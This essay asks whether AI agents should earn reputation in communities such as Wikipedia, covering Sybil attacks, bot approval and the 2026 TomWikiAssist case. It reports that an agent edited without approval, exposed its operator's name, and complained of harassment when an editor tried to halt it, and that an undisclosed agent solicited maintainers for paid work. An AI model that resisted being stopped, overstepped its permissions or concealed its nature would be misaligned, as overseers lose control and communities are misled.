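# Should AI agents earn reputation and credibility in human knowledge communities?

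## What a reputation score does in a knowledge community

A knowledge community is a group, usually online, whose members work together to produce and check information for others to use. Wikipedia is the best-known example. Others include Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions; X's Community Notes, where users write and rate corrections to posts; and Metaculus, where forecasters assign probabilities to future events. Most members don't know one another and many use pseudonyms, so they judge a contribution partly by the record of the account that made it. Many sites summarize that record in a reputation score, a number or badge that an account earns through its contributions.

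Some accounts on these sites are bots, which contribute automatically. The simplest bots run a script, a fixed set of instructions for a task such as correcting a date format across thousands of pages, so anyone who reads the script can work out what the bot will do. An AI agent is a bot that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as editing or posting, without a person approving each one. An agent is harder to predict because its next action depends on the model, its instructions and whatever text it reads as it works.

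A bot's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it. The operator is usually not the developer, the company that trained the model, and some operators understand little of what their agents produce. OpenClaw, a free program, lets almost anyone set up an agent that searches open-source software for security flaws and sends reports to the volunteers who maintain it. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), many people who now submit such reports lack the knowledge to answer a maintainer's follow-up questions. Popular projects used to get two or three reports a week, but some now get hundreds at once.

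Whether AI agents should earn reputation in knowledge communities is really three questions: whether an agent may hold an account, whether that account may earn a score, and whether the score may bring privileges (powers a community grants to accounts with enough standing) or a rank beside people. A community can say yes to one and no to the next. For example, it could let an agent post under a visible label but give it no points, or score it carefully but rank it separately from people.

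### Three jobs for one number

Readers use a reputation score to decide whom to believe. Judith Donath's essay *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community* describes how, in early online discussion groups, a writer's history of accurate contributions helped readers judge a new article. Believing the wrong writer could seriously harm them, for instance when the subject was nutrition.

A score also gives the account holder a reason to behave well. On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale, and later customers can see the ratings. After a mix-up, one seller sent the buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked them not to leave a negative comment, in order to protect future sales to other people.

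Finally, a reputation score controls access. Stack Overflow gives users editing and moderating powers as they earn points. GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, now lets a project accept proposed changes only from existing collaborators. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* presents this option as a way to relieve overloaded maintainers.

These jobs require different things of the account holder. A score can guide belief as long as past accuracy predicts future accuracy. A thermometer that has always read correctly deserves belief, even though it has no incentives. A score encourages good behaviour only if the holder would mind losing it. Using a score to grant access to votes or ratings usually requires this too, and also that no single party holds many accounts. An agent could therefore be fit for a score that guides readers but not for one that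 unlocks powers, and much of the disagreement about agents comes from people having different jobs in mind.

### The price of a fresh start

The incentive to behave well is fragile and depends on how much a cheat would lose. Suppose an account brings its owner 1 unit of benefit per period while it stays in good standing, and the owner values each period at 0.9 of the one before. The account's future is then worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. Suppose the owner could also cheat for a one-off gain of 5, perhaps by slipping an advertisement into an article. If the community always notices and expels the account, the owner would gain 5 but lose 9, and so would be worse off for cheating.

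That sum assumes that expulsion is final. If the owner can register again, and the new account regains full standing after two periods, the owner loses only those two periods, worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The 5 units gained by cheating exceed that loss by 3.29. An owner who cheats every time full standing returns collects 6 units every third period (the usual 1 plus the 5), worth about 22 in total, against 10 for an owner who stays honest from the start. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists both parts of this pattern among the standard attacks. "Whitewashing" is dropping a bad record for a new identity, and "oscillation" is building a reputation in order to exploit it, possibly repeatedly.

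The community can respond by lengthening probation. A cheat would lose 5.13 over eight periods, just enough to deter cheating. But honest newcomers have to wait the same eight periods, and they lose more than half of what the account would otherwise have been worth to them.

Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that a loss of this kind is unavoidable where people can freely take new names. In their model, a large population plays a repeated game in randomly matched pairs. If both players cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. In every period, a fraction α of the players leaves permanently, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name but not who is behind it, and players occasionally cheat by mistake.

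If names are permanent, almost everyone cooperates, because other players punish a cheat in the next round. A cheat who can freely change names avoids this by returning as a newcomer. Cooperation can still work if newcomers "pay their dues", which means letting veterans take advantage of them some of the time until they have a record. Average benefit then falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each period. When a tenth leave, which matches the 0.9 in the example above, the loss is about 5 percent.

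No stable arrangement does substantially better. Veterans must expect to do enough better than newcomers that nobody with a bad reputation wants to start over under a new name, and Friedman and Resnick show that the most efficient way to create that gap is to let veterans gain at newcomers' expense. An alternative is for everyone to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats. This works in theory, but a single mistake, even a mistyped key, would end cooperation for everyone.

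A five percent loss seems tolerable, and Friedman and Resnick judged that positive reputations alone can sustain a good deal of cooperation. The loss is low partly because one betrayal in their game gains a player only 1 unit, no more than an ordinary period of cooperation, and because veterans receive some of what newcomers lose. The loss is far larger in the worked example, where the temptation is 5 and probation benefits nobody. How much a community must demand of newcomers therefore depends on how much a trusted account could gain by abusing that trust.

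They also considered two solutions. An entry fee could replace dues and spare newcomers the mistreatment, but a fee high enough to deter the rich shuts out the poor. They preferred a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary checks a person's identity and certifies a single pseudonym for that person in a given community, using a cryptographic signature that keeps even the intermediary from learning which pseudonym it certified. Nobody has to use one, but anyone who declines looks like someone planning to leave. In the model this restores full cooperation, but it requires somebody to check identities.

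### Many names at once

Besides changing names one after another, a person can use many names at once. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this problem its usual name. In a Sybil attack, one party uses many false accounts to gain influence meant for many separate people. Douceur was writing about computer networks, where storing copies of a file on five machines adds no safety if all five are actually the same machine. Similarly, five favourable ratings are worth no more than one if they all come from the same person.

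Douceur's proofs rule out the obvious defences. If a site makes every applicant do a demanding task, such as solving a puzzle, a party with ten times the resources of the weakest honest applicant can pass as ten applicants. Unless the site tests everyone at the same moment, there is no limit at all, since the attacker can reuse the same resources for one test after another. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones also fails, because once enough false accounts are inside, they can vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to tie identities to separate parties, the attack is always possible in practice.

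The authority can be informal. Websites commonly ask for a phone number or a credit card. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that these are hard to collect in bulk and often depend on an identity check that another company has already made.

A registry for AI agents shows how bad ratings can get without such a check. Under the public standard ERC-8004, anyone can register an agent on a blockchain, and anyone except its owner or appointed operators can rate it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every rating on three blockchains up to May 2026 and flagged 73.5, 59.2 and 90.6 percent of the reviewers as coordinated false identities. On two of the three chains, removing those reviewers left more than three-quarters of the rated agents with no valid feedback. The median cost of faking a rating was under six cents on the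 most expensive chain and under half a cent on the other two. A marketplace with free entry and no moderators is close to a worst case, and the percentages depend on the researchers' detection method.

Moderators do not always solve the problem, though. Digg, a relaunched site where users vote on links, cut most of its team in March 2026. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed both a failure to win users from established rivals and an influx of AI agents and automated accounts (Singh, 2026, *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge*, Reuters). In a statement quoted by Slashdot, Mezzell wrote that banning tens of thousands of accounts and bringing in outside vendors had not been enough.

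### Where agents strain the assumptions

Douceur opened his paper with Donath's remark that one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Time and energy limit how many a person can create, but agents loosen that limit a great deal. On Moltbook, a forum built for AI agents where each has a karma score, 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, and it could not tell an agent from a human with a script. When one model runs many accounts, they are also likely to share its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people.

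Automated labour also undermines dues. In February 2026 an account under the name Kai Gritun appeared on GitHub and within two weeks proposed 103 changes to 95 projects. An AI agent was running it, and the profile carried no disclosure, meaning a visible statement that an account or text is the product of AI. Maintainers accepted several of the changes. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that the agent then emailed maintainers to ask for paid work and cited the accepted code as proof of competence. The record was some evidence of competence, since people had looked at the code and accepted it, but it was worth very little as dues. Dues deter because they require effort from the newcomer, and an agent can do the work of a diligent beginner on dozens of accounts in parallel. After an expulsion, an operator with spare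 accounts already in good standing can switch to one of them without waiting even one period.

The model behind an account can also change overnight. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists "model swapping", the substitution of an altered or malicious model, among the threats to any identity scheme for agents. A legitimate upgrade causes the same problem, because the account keeps its name and score while its record describes a system that no longer writes the posts. People change too, and sometimes sell their accounts, but a person's competence rarely changes completely in a day.

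Losing the 9 units matters only to a party that values the account's future, and an agent may not. Its operator may, in which case the incentive can still work through the operator, provided that the operator loses something when the account is expelled. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models markets in which agents sell services. In that model, reputation keeps an agent honest only if the loss of standing, plus the cost of starting again, outweighs the one-off gain from cheating. A better reputation attracts more business, which makes the account more valuable to keep but also increases the possible gain from cheating. Similarly, in a knowledge community, a false statement from a trusted account spreads further than one from a newcomer. Tying each agent to an identifiable operator would restore some of the missing incentive, if communities can find a workable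 way to do it.

Wikipedia, Stack Overflow, Community Notes, Metaculus and online debate forums have had to settle these questions in practice.

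## Wikipedia's bot approvals: permission without standing

Wikipedia had to decide how far to trust automated accounts long before language models existed. On English Wikipedia, a committee of volunteers with programming experience, the Bot Approvals Group, has handled this in some form since 2004. Under its system, a bot can have an account and make millions of edits without gaining any standing of its own.

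Bots can edit far faster than people, and each of their edits gets less scrutiny, so a faulty bot can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. Wikipedia's bot policy, as of May 2024, therefore bars bots from editing articles until the Bot Approvals Group approves the specific task.

### How a bot gets permission

An operator starts by filing a public request. It must state exactly what the bot will do, how often and how fast, and link to discussions showing that other editors want the work done. The operator's reputation, rather than the bot's, matters at this point, because the operator must be an editor in good standing with experience of that kind of task.

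*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes a request that Adam Shoreland made in February 2013. Each Wikipedia article used to carry a hidden list of links to the same article in other languages. A new central database, Wikidata, had made these lists redundant, and Shoreland proposed that a bot named Addbot delete them after checking that Wikidata held the same links. It was the 32nd task Shoreland had applied for under that account. Members of the group discussed and approved it within two days.

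Most requests include a short trial. The bot makes a limited number of edits at a pace people can check, and the operator must review the results and repair any mistakes. An editor who rewrote this part of the policy in 2012 explained on its talk page (*Bot policy/Archive 25*) that it emphasized the operator's duty because, in a couple of recent requests, operators had fixed nothing until the group pointed out the errors. The group can extend a trial or turn the request down. It can also skip the trial for a simple, uncontroversial task, especially if it trusts the operator, and it can reject a controversial task immediately, especially from a new editor.

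After approval, a bureaucrat (a user who can assign such rights) gives the account the bot flag. The flag lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes, where volunteers look for problems. This privilege reduces scrutiny, but the bot has permission only for the approved task. A bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles needs further approval before it can remove deleted files.

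Permission is also easy to lose. Any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or strays from its task, and any editor can ask for a re-examination, which can lead the group to revoke the approval or add conditions. If both the bot and its operator are inactive for two years, the approval expires and the operator has to apply again. The policy quotes an editor who compares approval to a driving licence, which even a skilled driver needs and which doesn't make it legal to speed.

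### Whose record it is

The policy treats a bot account as an alternative account of its operator, whose own account must be identified prominently on the bot's user page. The operator is responsible for everything the bot does and for repairing any damage, even if the operator lets other editors switch the bot on and off. Bots that take commands from other editors must verify who is behind each edit and publicly name that person.

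Under Wikipedia's bot policy, operators should not use the bot account to answer messages about the bot. They have to reply themselves, promptly and politely, as a condition of running it. This rule hardly matters for a simple script, which can't hold a conversation, but a language model agent could produce fluent apologies and explanations indefinitely while its operator ignored the messages.

The rules for bots with administrator powers, such as deleting pages or blocking users, show most clearly that Wikipedia trusts the operator rather than the bot. Only an administrator may run one. If that person loses administrator status, the bot loses it too, however well it has worked, unless the person stepped down voluntarily and without controversy.

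This arrangement deals with much of the problem of new names being easy to create. Registering a new bot does not wipe out a bad record, because the record belongs to the operator, and an operator who abuses a bot puts their own account at risk. Honest operators also don't have to rebuild their reputation with each new bot. Wikipedia does not check legal identities, so a disgraced operator could return as a new editor, but they would have to build up another history of good editing before the group was likely to approve anything. An agent like the one behind the Kai Gritun account could build much of that history for them.

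The policy also limits what kind of work a bot can do. Unsupervised bots generally may not make changes that depend on context, which rules out even correcting spelling. In an example from Wikipedia's *Bots/Dictionary* page, "Dr. Suess" is probably a misspelling of the children's author Dr. Seuss, but it could be a correct reference to the scientist Hans Suess. This rule makes trials informative, because good results on fifty pages are strong evidence about the next five thousand only if the bot does essentially the same thing on all of them. Almost everything in writing an article depends on context, so an agent that writes articles would fall outside what the group normally approves, however well it writes.

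The policy allows two exceptions. The operator can show that no errors will occur, for instance by supplying a complete list of changes in advance, or the community can agree to let the bot run unsupervised. The policy's example of the second is a bot that reverts vandalism with an error rate the community has accepted.

### ClueBot NG and an agreed rate of error

ClueBot NG is one such bot. It looks for vandalism, such as insults in an article, and undoes it, usually within seconds. Earlier bots used hand-written rules and lists of banned words. According to Wikipedia's ClueBot NG user page, they caught only 5 to 10 percent of vandalism and also reverted quite a few good edits, because many suspicious-looking words have legitimate uses.

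ClueBot NG's developers instead trained it on a large set of edits that people had labelled as vandalism or constructive. When a new edit arrives, the program compares how often each added word appeared in the two groups and combines the results into a probability that the edit is vandalism. It does the same for two-word phrases. A neural network then uses these probabilities and other statistics about the edit to produce a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the bot reverts the edit unless one of several filters prevents it.

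People choose the maximum false-positive rate, the share of constructive edits that the bot may wrongly class as vandalism. The software then finds the threshold that catches the most vandalism within that limit, based on labelled edits kept out of training. The bot caught about 55 percent of vandalism at the earlier limit of 0.25 percent, and about 40 percent at the 2024 limit of 0.1 percent.

Suppose 2,000 of every 20,000 edits are vandalism. At the earlier setting, the bot would correctly revert 1,100 of them and wrongly revert 45 of the 18,000 good edits. At the stricter setting, it would correctly revert 800 and wrongly revert 18. The change saves 27 good edits but leaves people 300 more acts of vandalism to handle, or about eleven for each good edit saved. Even at the stricter setting, about 2 percent of the bot's reverts would be mistakes. The 0.1 percent figure is much lower because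 it is a share of all good edits, not of reverts. The filters reduce the number of mistakes further.

Editors argued about this trade-off from the start. On 20 November 2010, an editor complained on Wikipedia's request for approval of ClueBot NG, *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2*, that the bot was reverting good-faith edits, and gave two examples. Crispy1989, who developed the detection engine, replied within 15 minutes that most wrongly reverted edits were poor in some way, and that people generally accepted a 0.25 percent false positive rate in exchange for removing more than half of all vandalism. Crispy1989 also predicted that reverts with no apparent reason would virtually disappear as the training data grew. But in 2024 the bot's user page described false positives as essentially inevitable and acknowledged that some had no apparent reason.

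If the bot wrongly reverts an edit, the editor can make it again, remove the warning from their talk page and report the mistake. The maintainers examine reports and try to improve the program. Two named operators are responsible for the bot, and if it malfunctions more seriously, any administrator can turn it off by changing one page to "False".

ClueBot NG's filters consider only the reputation of human editors. The bot leaves an edit alone if the editor is on a whitelist, or has made enough edits and received few enough warnings. Its remaining mistakes therefore fall mainly on newcomers, who have the least experience challenging them. Geiger and Halfaker mention earlier research that raised this concern about anti-vandalism bots. ClueBot NG gets no similar benefit from its own record. Editors have posted many awards on its user page, including one for reaching five million edits, but under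 the policy it would still need a new approval to take on a different task.

ClueBot NG is the closest precedent for AI agents on Wikipedia, because even its developers can't always explain why it reverted a particular edit. The community accepted it based on its measured error rate. It could rely on that rate because the bot makes one yes-or-no decision, people can label the right answer, and editors whose edits are wrongly reverted have a strong reason to complain. A false sentence with a plausible citation could stay in an article for years because no one has the same reason to notice it.

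### Do Wikipedia's bots fight?

Bots approved one task at a time might still work against each other. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) argued in *Even Good Bots Fight* that this was happening. They counted reverts, meaning edits that restore an earlier version of a page, in 13 language editions over Wikipedia's first ten years. On English Wikipedia, each bot had reverted other bots 105 times on average, while people had reverted one another about 3 times each. The bot average was 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on German Wikipedia.

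Much of this gap exists because bots edit so much more. About 0.2 percent of bots' edits on English Wikipedia were reverts of other bots, while about 7.9 percent of people's edits were reverts of other people. But where one bot had reverted another, the reverts went both ways in 46 percent of pairs, compared with 9 percent of pairs of people. Tsvetkova and colleagues described the bots' conflicts as wasteful disagreements that could last for years, and suggested that they arose because bot owners had no formal way to coordinate.

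Geiger and Halfaker collected 924,945 reverts between bots, from seven language editions up to the end of 2016, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Of the 561,936 in articles, about 94 percent drew no revert in return from the other bot on the same article. Half came at least 62 days after the original edit, which is very slow if the bots were fighting. The two studies' figures for retaliation seem to conflict because they measure different things. If bot A reverts bot B on one article and B reverts A on another, the earlier study counts the pair as reciprocal, while the later one counts neither revert as reciprocated.

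Most of these reverts were maintenance. When someone renames an article, the old title becomes a redirect that sends readers to the new one. If the article is renamed again, the oldest title points to a page that is itself a redirect, and a bot fixes this by pointing it to the current title. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on Japan–United States relations, and Xqbot updated an old redirect. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again. This restored the exact text from before Xqbot's edit, so it counted as a revert, even though both bots were running the same code for the same purpose. Fixing redirects and updating links between languages accounted for 95.8 percent of the reverts in articles. Addbot alone reverted other bots 146,614 times in March 2013 while carrying out the task Shoreland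 had got approved.

Geiger and Halfaker then looked for reverts that went back and forth within 180 days and removed the types they knew to be routine. That left 3,007, or about 0.5 percent of the reverts in articles. Their most cautious estimate of genuine conflict was 4 percent. Both were long-standing Wikipedia volunteers, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, so they had an interest in the outcome. But they published their data and code, and their explanation fits the earlier finding by Tsvetkova and colleagues that most of the disagreement involved bots handling links between languages. Tsvetkova's team thought this conflict had probably ended once Wikidata took over those links in 2013.

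Some of the conflicts were real. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote its links in a long form, which FrescoBot had approval to shorten. They undid each other's work 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. The approvals group had considered each task separately, and nobody had seen that they were incompatible. In July 2016 a bug caused Cyberbot II to delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair, and AnomieBOT kept restoring them. They reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages. Cyberbot II kept labelling its edits as rescuing sources, because its developer had written the label to describe what the bot was meant to do.

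In every genuine conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, Wikipedia editors had already found and resolved the problem. Cyberbot II's developer switched it off, fixed the bug and posted an explanation. A dispute over which pages Mathbot should link to took two months and 17,500 words of argument, but it ended in a compromise that Mathbot's developer could put into code. Geiger and Halfaker concluded that researchers should study a bot and its developer as a single unit. Their cases support this, since each repair depended on a developer whom others could reach and who could change the program predictably. A developer has less control over an agent built on a language model, because a new instruction may not reliably change what the agent does.

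### Operators who never apply

All of this depends on operators coming forward or other editors recognising a bot. Editors had already faced a similar problem with some human users, who made large numbers of careless edits that looked like the work of a badly written bot, then derailed complaints by insisting they had made every edit by hand. The policy now has a rule for "meatbots", which requires such disruption to stop whether a person or a program made the edits.

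Under that rule, nobody has to prove that an account is automated, which helps against undisclosed agents. But the rule is about speed and scale, and an agent can edit as slowly as a person. In March 2026 editors disagreed over whether the rule covered such agents, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. The agent TomWikiAssist had edited for several days without approval before an administrator blocked it.

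## AI agents on Wikipedia in 2026: TomWikiAssist and the rule against AI-written text

TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026. Its operator had built it on Claude, Anthropic's language model, and ran it with OpenClaw, the free program used to produce many of the security reports that now overwhelm open-source projects. It edited articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several new ones. The agent later said in a blog post, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, that it had written the articles Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight.

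### Disclosure, block and complaint

On 6 March, the volunteer patrollers who review every new article on English Wikipedia flagged TomWikiAssist's work because it read like AI writing. The agent soon replied that it was an AI. Without being asked, it also put a disclosure on its user page, adding that it took responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing of everything it contributed. The Wikipedian, a newsletter about the site, judged the agent's Long Bets article a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert one.

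It's hard to say what that promise was worth. An agent can check a citation, and perhaps TomWikiAssist did. But taking responsibility also means fixing mistakes and having something to lose. Wikipedia's bot policy therefore makes the operator responsible, but editors did not know who ran TomWikiAssist.

An administrator blocked the account as an unapproved bot. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* identifies the administrator as Chaotic Enby, the username of Ilyas Lebleu. Lebleu also proposed the stricter rule on AI text that Wikipedia adopted later that month.

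Blocked users can usually still write on their own talk pages. Less than a week later, the administrator used TomWikiAssist's page to ask what the agent had been for, in case it was still running. A day later it answered at length and gave what it said was its operator's full name, which, according to The Wikipedian, nobody had asked for. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing another user's real identity, so the answer may have broken a rule, but editors couldn't tell whether the name was correct or whom to hold responsible for publishing it. The approval process avoids this problem by asking for the operator's Wikipedia account, which gives editors someone to contact without exposing a legal name.

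An editor twice tried to halt the agent by posting a text string. This worked only the first time, apparently because the operator changed the agent's code before the second attempt. After that attempt, TomWikiAssist posted a formal complaint about the editor on its own talk page. It said the editor had broken the site's civility rule by calling it a "clanker", a slur for robots, and had harassed it by trying to halt it. It also called questions about its operator's identity an attack on a private individual, although it had already published the operator's name. The block kept it from filing the complaint on the noticeboard where administrators handle such disputes, so it asked any uninvolved editor to do so. It then lost access to its talk page too.

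In The Wikipedian's account the operator never joined the discussion, although Wikipedia requires operators to answer messages about their bots themselves.

The agent wrote on its blog that the block was "fair" but objected to the questions that followed. Editors had asked whether its owner had told it to edit Wikipedia, which it called "a question about agency" rather than about policy. It didn't mention the complaint it had filed. It also warned other agents on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, where one of them offered sympathetic advice.

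The agent's operator, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent, eventually told 404 Media that Wikipedia lacked important material and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that he considered the block an overreaction and objected to the attempts to halt the agent and find out who ran it. In an interview with Nieman Lab, summarized in Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, he said he didn't see the big deal and thought the community had its head in the sand.

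Jacobs also told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, so the blog posts are poor evidence of what an agent would do unprompted. Their argument still deserves an answer, whoever thought of it.

### An agent at human speed

Most bots are easy to spot because they edit faster than a person could. According to The Wikipedian, TomWikiAssist kept to a human pace and volume. The agent, however, wrote that it had been editing "at scale" and for weeks, but The Wikipedian dates the agent's first edits to the same week patrollers flagged it.

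Patrollers caught TomWikiAssist because it created new articles, which they always review. Edits to existing articles aren't guaranteed a review, so an agent that added two sourced sentences a day to them would have been caught only if someone happened to look closely.

Slow editing limits the harm that one account can do, but an operator can run many accounts. Fifty agents making 20 edits a day each would make 1,000 edits a day in total. Each account would still look like a keen volunteer's, so a rule based on the speed of individual accounts would not catch any of them.

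On 19 March, editors reported a second account, HermeneuticMind, for what looked like AI-written edits to a range of articles. It used home internet connections that hid where it was running, and it ignored warnings. Unlike TomWikiAssist, it disclosed nothing and never argued. It stopped editing, and an administrator blocked it. Without a disclosure, editors could only suspect that it was an agent rather than a person pasting from a chatbot. TomWikiAssist was open about being an agent and was blocked too, so future operators have little reason to disclose that they are running one.

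Some editors suspected that even TomWikiAssist was a person posing as an AI agent. Another editor answered that this made no practical difference, and that anyone in the discussion could probably build an agent that would edit Wikipedia undetected. Nobody tested that claim. The discussion had begun in mid-February, before either case, and had drawn more than 140 comments by the time The Wikipedian described it.

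### The guideline of 20 March

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. The earlier rule, which became a guideline on 24 November 2025, covered only new articles generated from scratch (Willison, 2025). TomWikiAssist's new articles broke that rule, but its changes to existing articles didn't, and the clearest objection to those changes was that it had no approval as a bot. The March guideline covers both new articles and changes to existing ones.

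Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) describe two exceptions to the rule in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, a report in Wikipedia's community newspaper, the Signpost. Editors may ask a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing and use some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate guidance. According to Quartz, they must know the original language well enough to check the translation. An agent working alone can't use either exception, because both require a person to check the text.

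The guideline's stated reason is that AI-generated text often violates several of the site's core content policies. Two of these are "verifiability", which requires that readers be able to check material against a published source, and "no original research", which bars claims not found in any published source. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) mentions both. A language model can breach them while sounding reasonable, by inventing a source or by citing a real one for a sentence it doesn't support. Even copyediting carries this risk, since a small change of wording can alter a sentence's meaning so that its source no longer supports it.

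Workload was also a factor. Lebleu told 404 Media that editors were "being overwhelmed" by reports to administrators about AI text. An earlier attempt to expand the November rule had failed, although participants in the discussion generally agreed that the site needed something similar. By March, in Lebleu's words, cautious optimism was "turning to genuine worry".

Wikipedia editors voted 40 to 2 for the rule against AI-written text, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Editors are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count votes, but the result was not close on either basis. Bluerasberry and colleagues describe the consensus as "SNOW-like", a reference to Wikipedia's custom of ending a debate early when one side has a snowball's chance in hell.

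The guideline doesn't restrict other kinds of automation. ClueBot NG can still revert vandalism, and the community could approve an AI agent for work that doesn't involve writing articles. But an agent can't earn standing as a writer on English Wikipedia, because it has no permitted way to build a record.

Later in the year, the site kept the rule and added technical checks. In September 2026, English Wikipedia introduced a filter for citations that may have come from a chatbot. It also turned on a warning that appears when someone pastes text containing hidden traces of chatbot output, and other language editions got the warning in October. The warning will mostly help with people who copy from chatbots, since an agent doesn't need to paste text.

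### German Wikipedia's vote

German Wikipedia had already gone further. In a vote that ended on 15 February 2026, 208 editors supported a ban on text generated or edited with language models, and 108 opposed it. *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026), a brochure from Wikimedia Deutschland, the association that supports the German edition, reports that the community agreed on the principle that contributors should write their own encyclopedic texts.

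The German policy bans AI-written text and AI tools that make edits without a person reviewing each one, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). It also applies to discussion pages, so TomWikiAssist's complaint would itself have been a violation. Even some supporters thought that covering discussions went too far. English Wikipedia has a milder rule, which lets editors close a new discussion topic if no human is willing to put the case in their own words, as *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* explains.

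The German exceptions resemble the English ones. Editors may use AI to correct spelling and grammar, and they may use machine translations they have fully checked. They may also use AI for research if they evaluate the material themselves. Administrators can permanently block repeat offenders, but only on very clear evidence, and they should not block anyone in a doubtful case.

Opponents argued that a decision this far-reaching needed a two-thirds majority. The German ban received 65.8 percent of the 316 votes for and against, three votes short. The English guideline passed by a far wider margin, but only about 40 people took part, so the German vote may better reflect how divided experienced editors are.

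Editors on other language editions have been more open to AI. Wikimedia Deutschland describes a tool called WikiVault, in use on Korean Wikipedia since April 2025, that helps editors translate and draft articles with AI. Its creator calls it a "starting assistant", not a replacement for editors. An editor on the Wikipedia in Kannada, a language of southern India, recommends drafting articles with AI to expand a small edition, as long as people check every article.

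### Should the author matter if the text is good?

Heise online's *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban* reports that opponents of the ban argued Wikipedia should judge the result and not how someone produced it. TomWikiAssist made a similar complaint, writing that its edits had cited verifiable sources and that editors had then questioned whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its own subjects.

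This is a weak objection to the block. The agent had no approval, and whoever sends a bot to Wikipedia has to explain who runs it and why. The editors asked roughly the same questions that every applicant for bot approval answers before a trial. The block also didn't depend on the agent's edits being bad. The Wikipedian thought that the agent had caused far more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia.

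The complaint is stronger against the March guideline. The guideline bars an agent from adding a sentence that a person could add with the same sound source, however much accurate work the agent does. If a contributor's record is supposed to show whether they are reliable, the guideline makes that record irrelevant for agents.

Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly because "you can't really trust it enough" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He acknowledged that newer models invent fewer facts, but said the problem was still "very, very bad". He did see a use for agents in alerting editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. A mistake there would waste an editor's time but would not reach readers. Since Wales's argument rests on error rates, it should weaken as models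 improve, and measuring agents' accuracy over time would be the natural way to find out when it no longer holds.

Lebleu told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause disruption on a larger scale than a person can, even a person using a language model. Suppose an agent writes an article with 20 citations in two minutes, and a volunteer needs three minutes to check each citation. Checking the article takes an hour, so keeping up with a single agent running without a break would take 30 people checking around the clock. Volunteers would have to do this work even if every citation were correct, because they can't know that without checking.

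Communities usually reduce this labour by checking contributors with good records less often. That works less well for an agent because its operator can change the system behind the account at any time, as Jacobs seems to have done during the dispute. The volume argument is therefore stronger than the accuracy argument, but a community could partly answer it if it could verify which system was writing.

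Judging by results works only where enough people can read the language and have time to check. Greenlandic Wikipedia had too few such people. Wikimedia Deutschland reports that its administrator, Kenneth Wehr, put the whole Greenlandic project up for discussion because incorrect AI-assisted translations were increasingly flooding it, and it has since shut down.

Some editors value human authorship for its own sake. Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that it is important to Wikipedians "that our content be written by humans", and hoped that readers would come to see the advantages. Supporters of the German ban proposed "By humans, for humans" as a seal of quality. An agent could not overcome this objection by being accurate, because the objection concerns what kind of project Wikipedia should be. It seems legitimate for volunteers to decide this about their own project, much as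 an amateur orchestra may decline to use recordings. But their preference does not show that an agent's work is unreliable, and a community with a different purpose could reasonably decide otherwise.

### People accused of using AI

A rule about how someone wrote a text is harder to enforce than a rule about what the text contains. Anyone can check whether a source supports a sentence, but they can't tell from the sentence who or what wrote it. During the German vote, one participant called the ban well-intentioned but unenforceable without a way to detect AI-written text.

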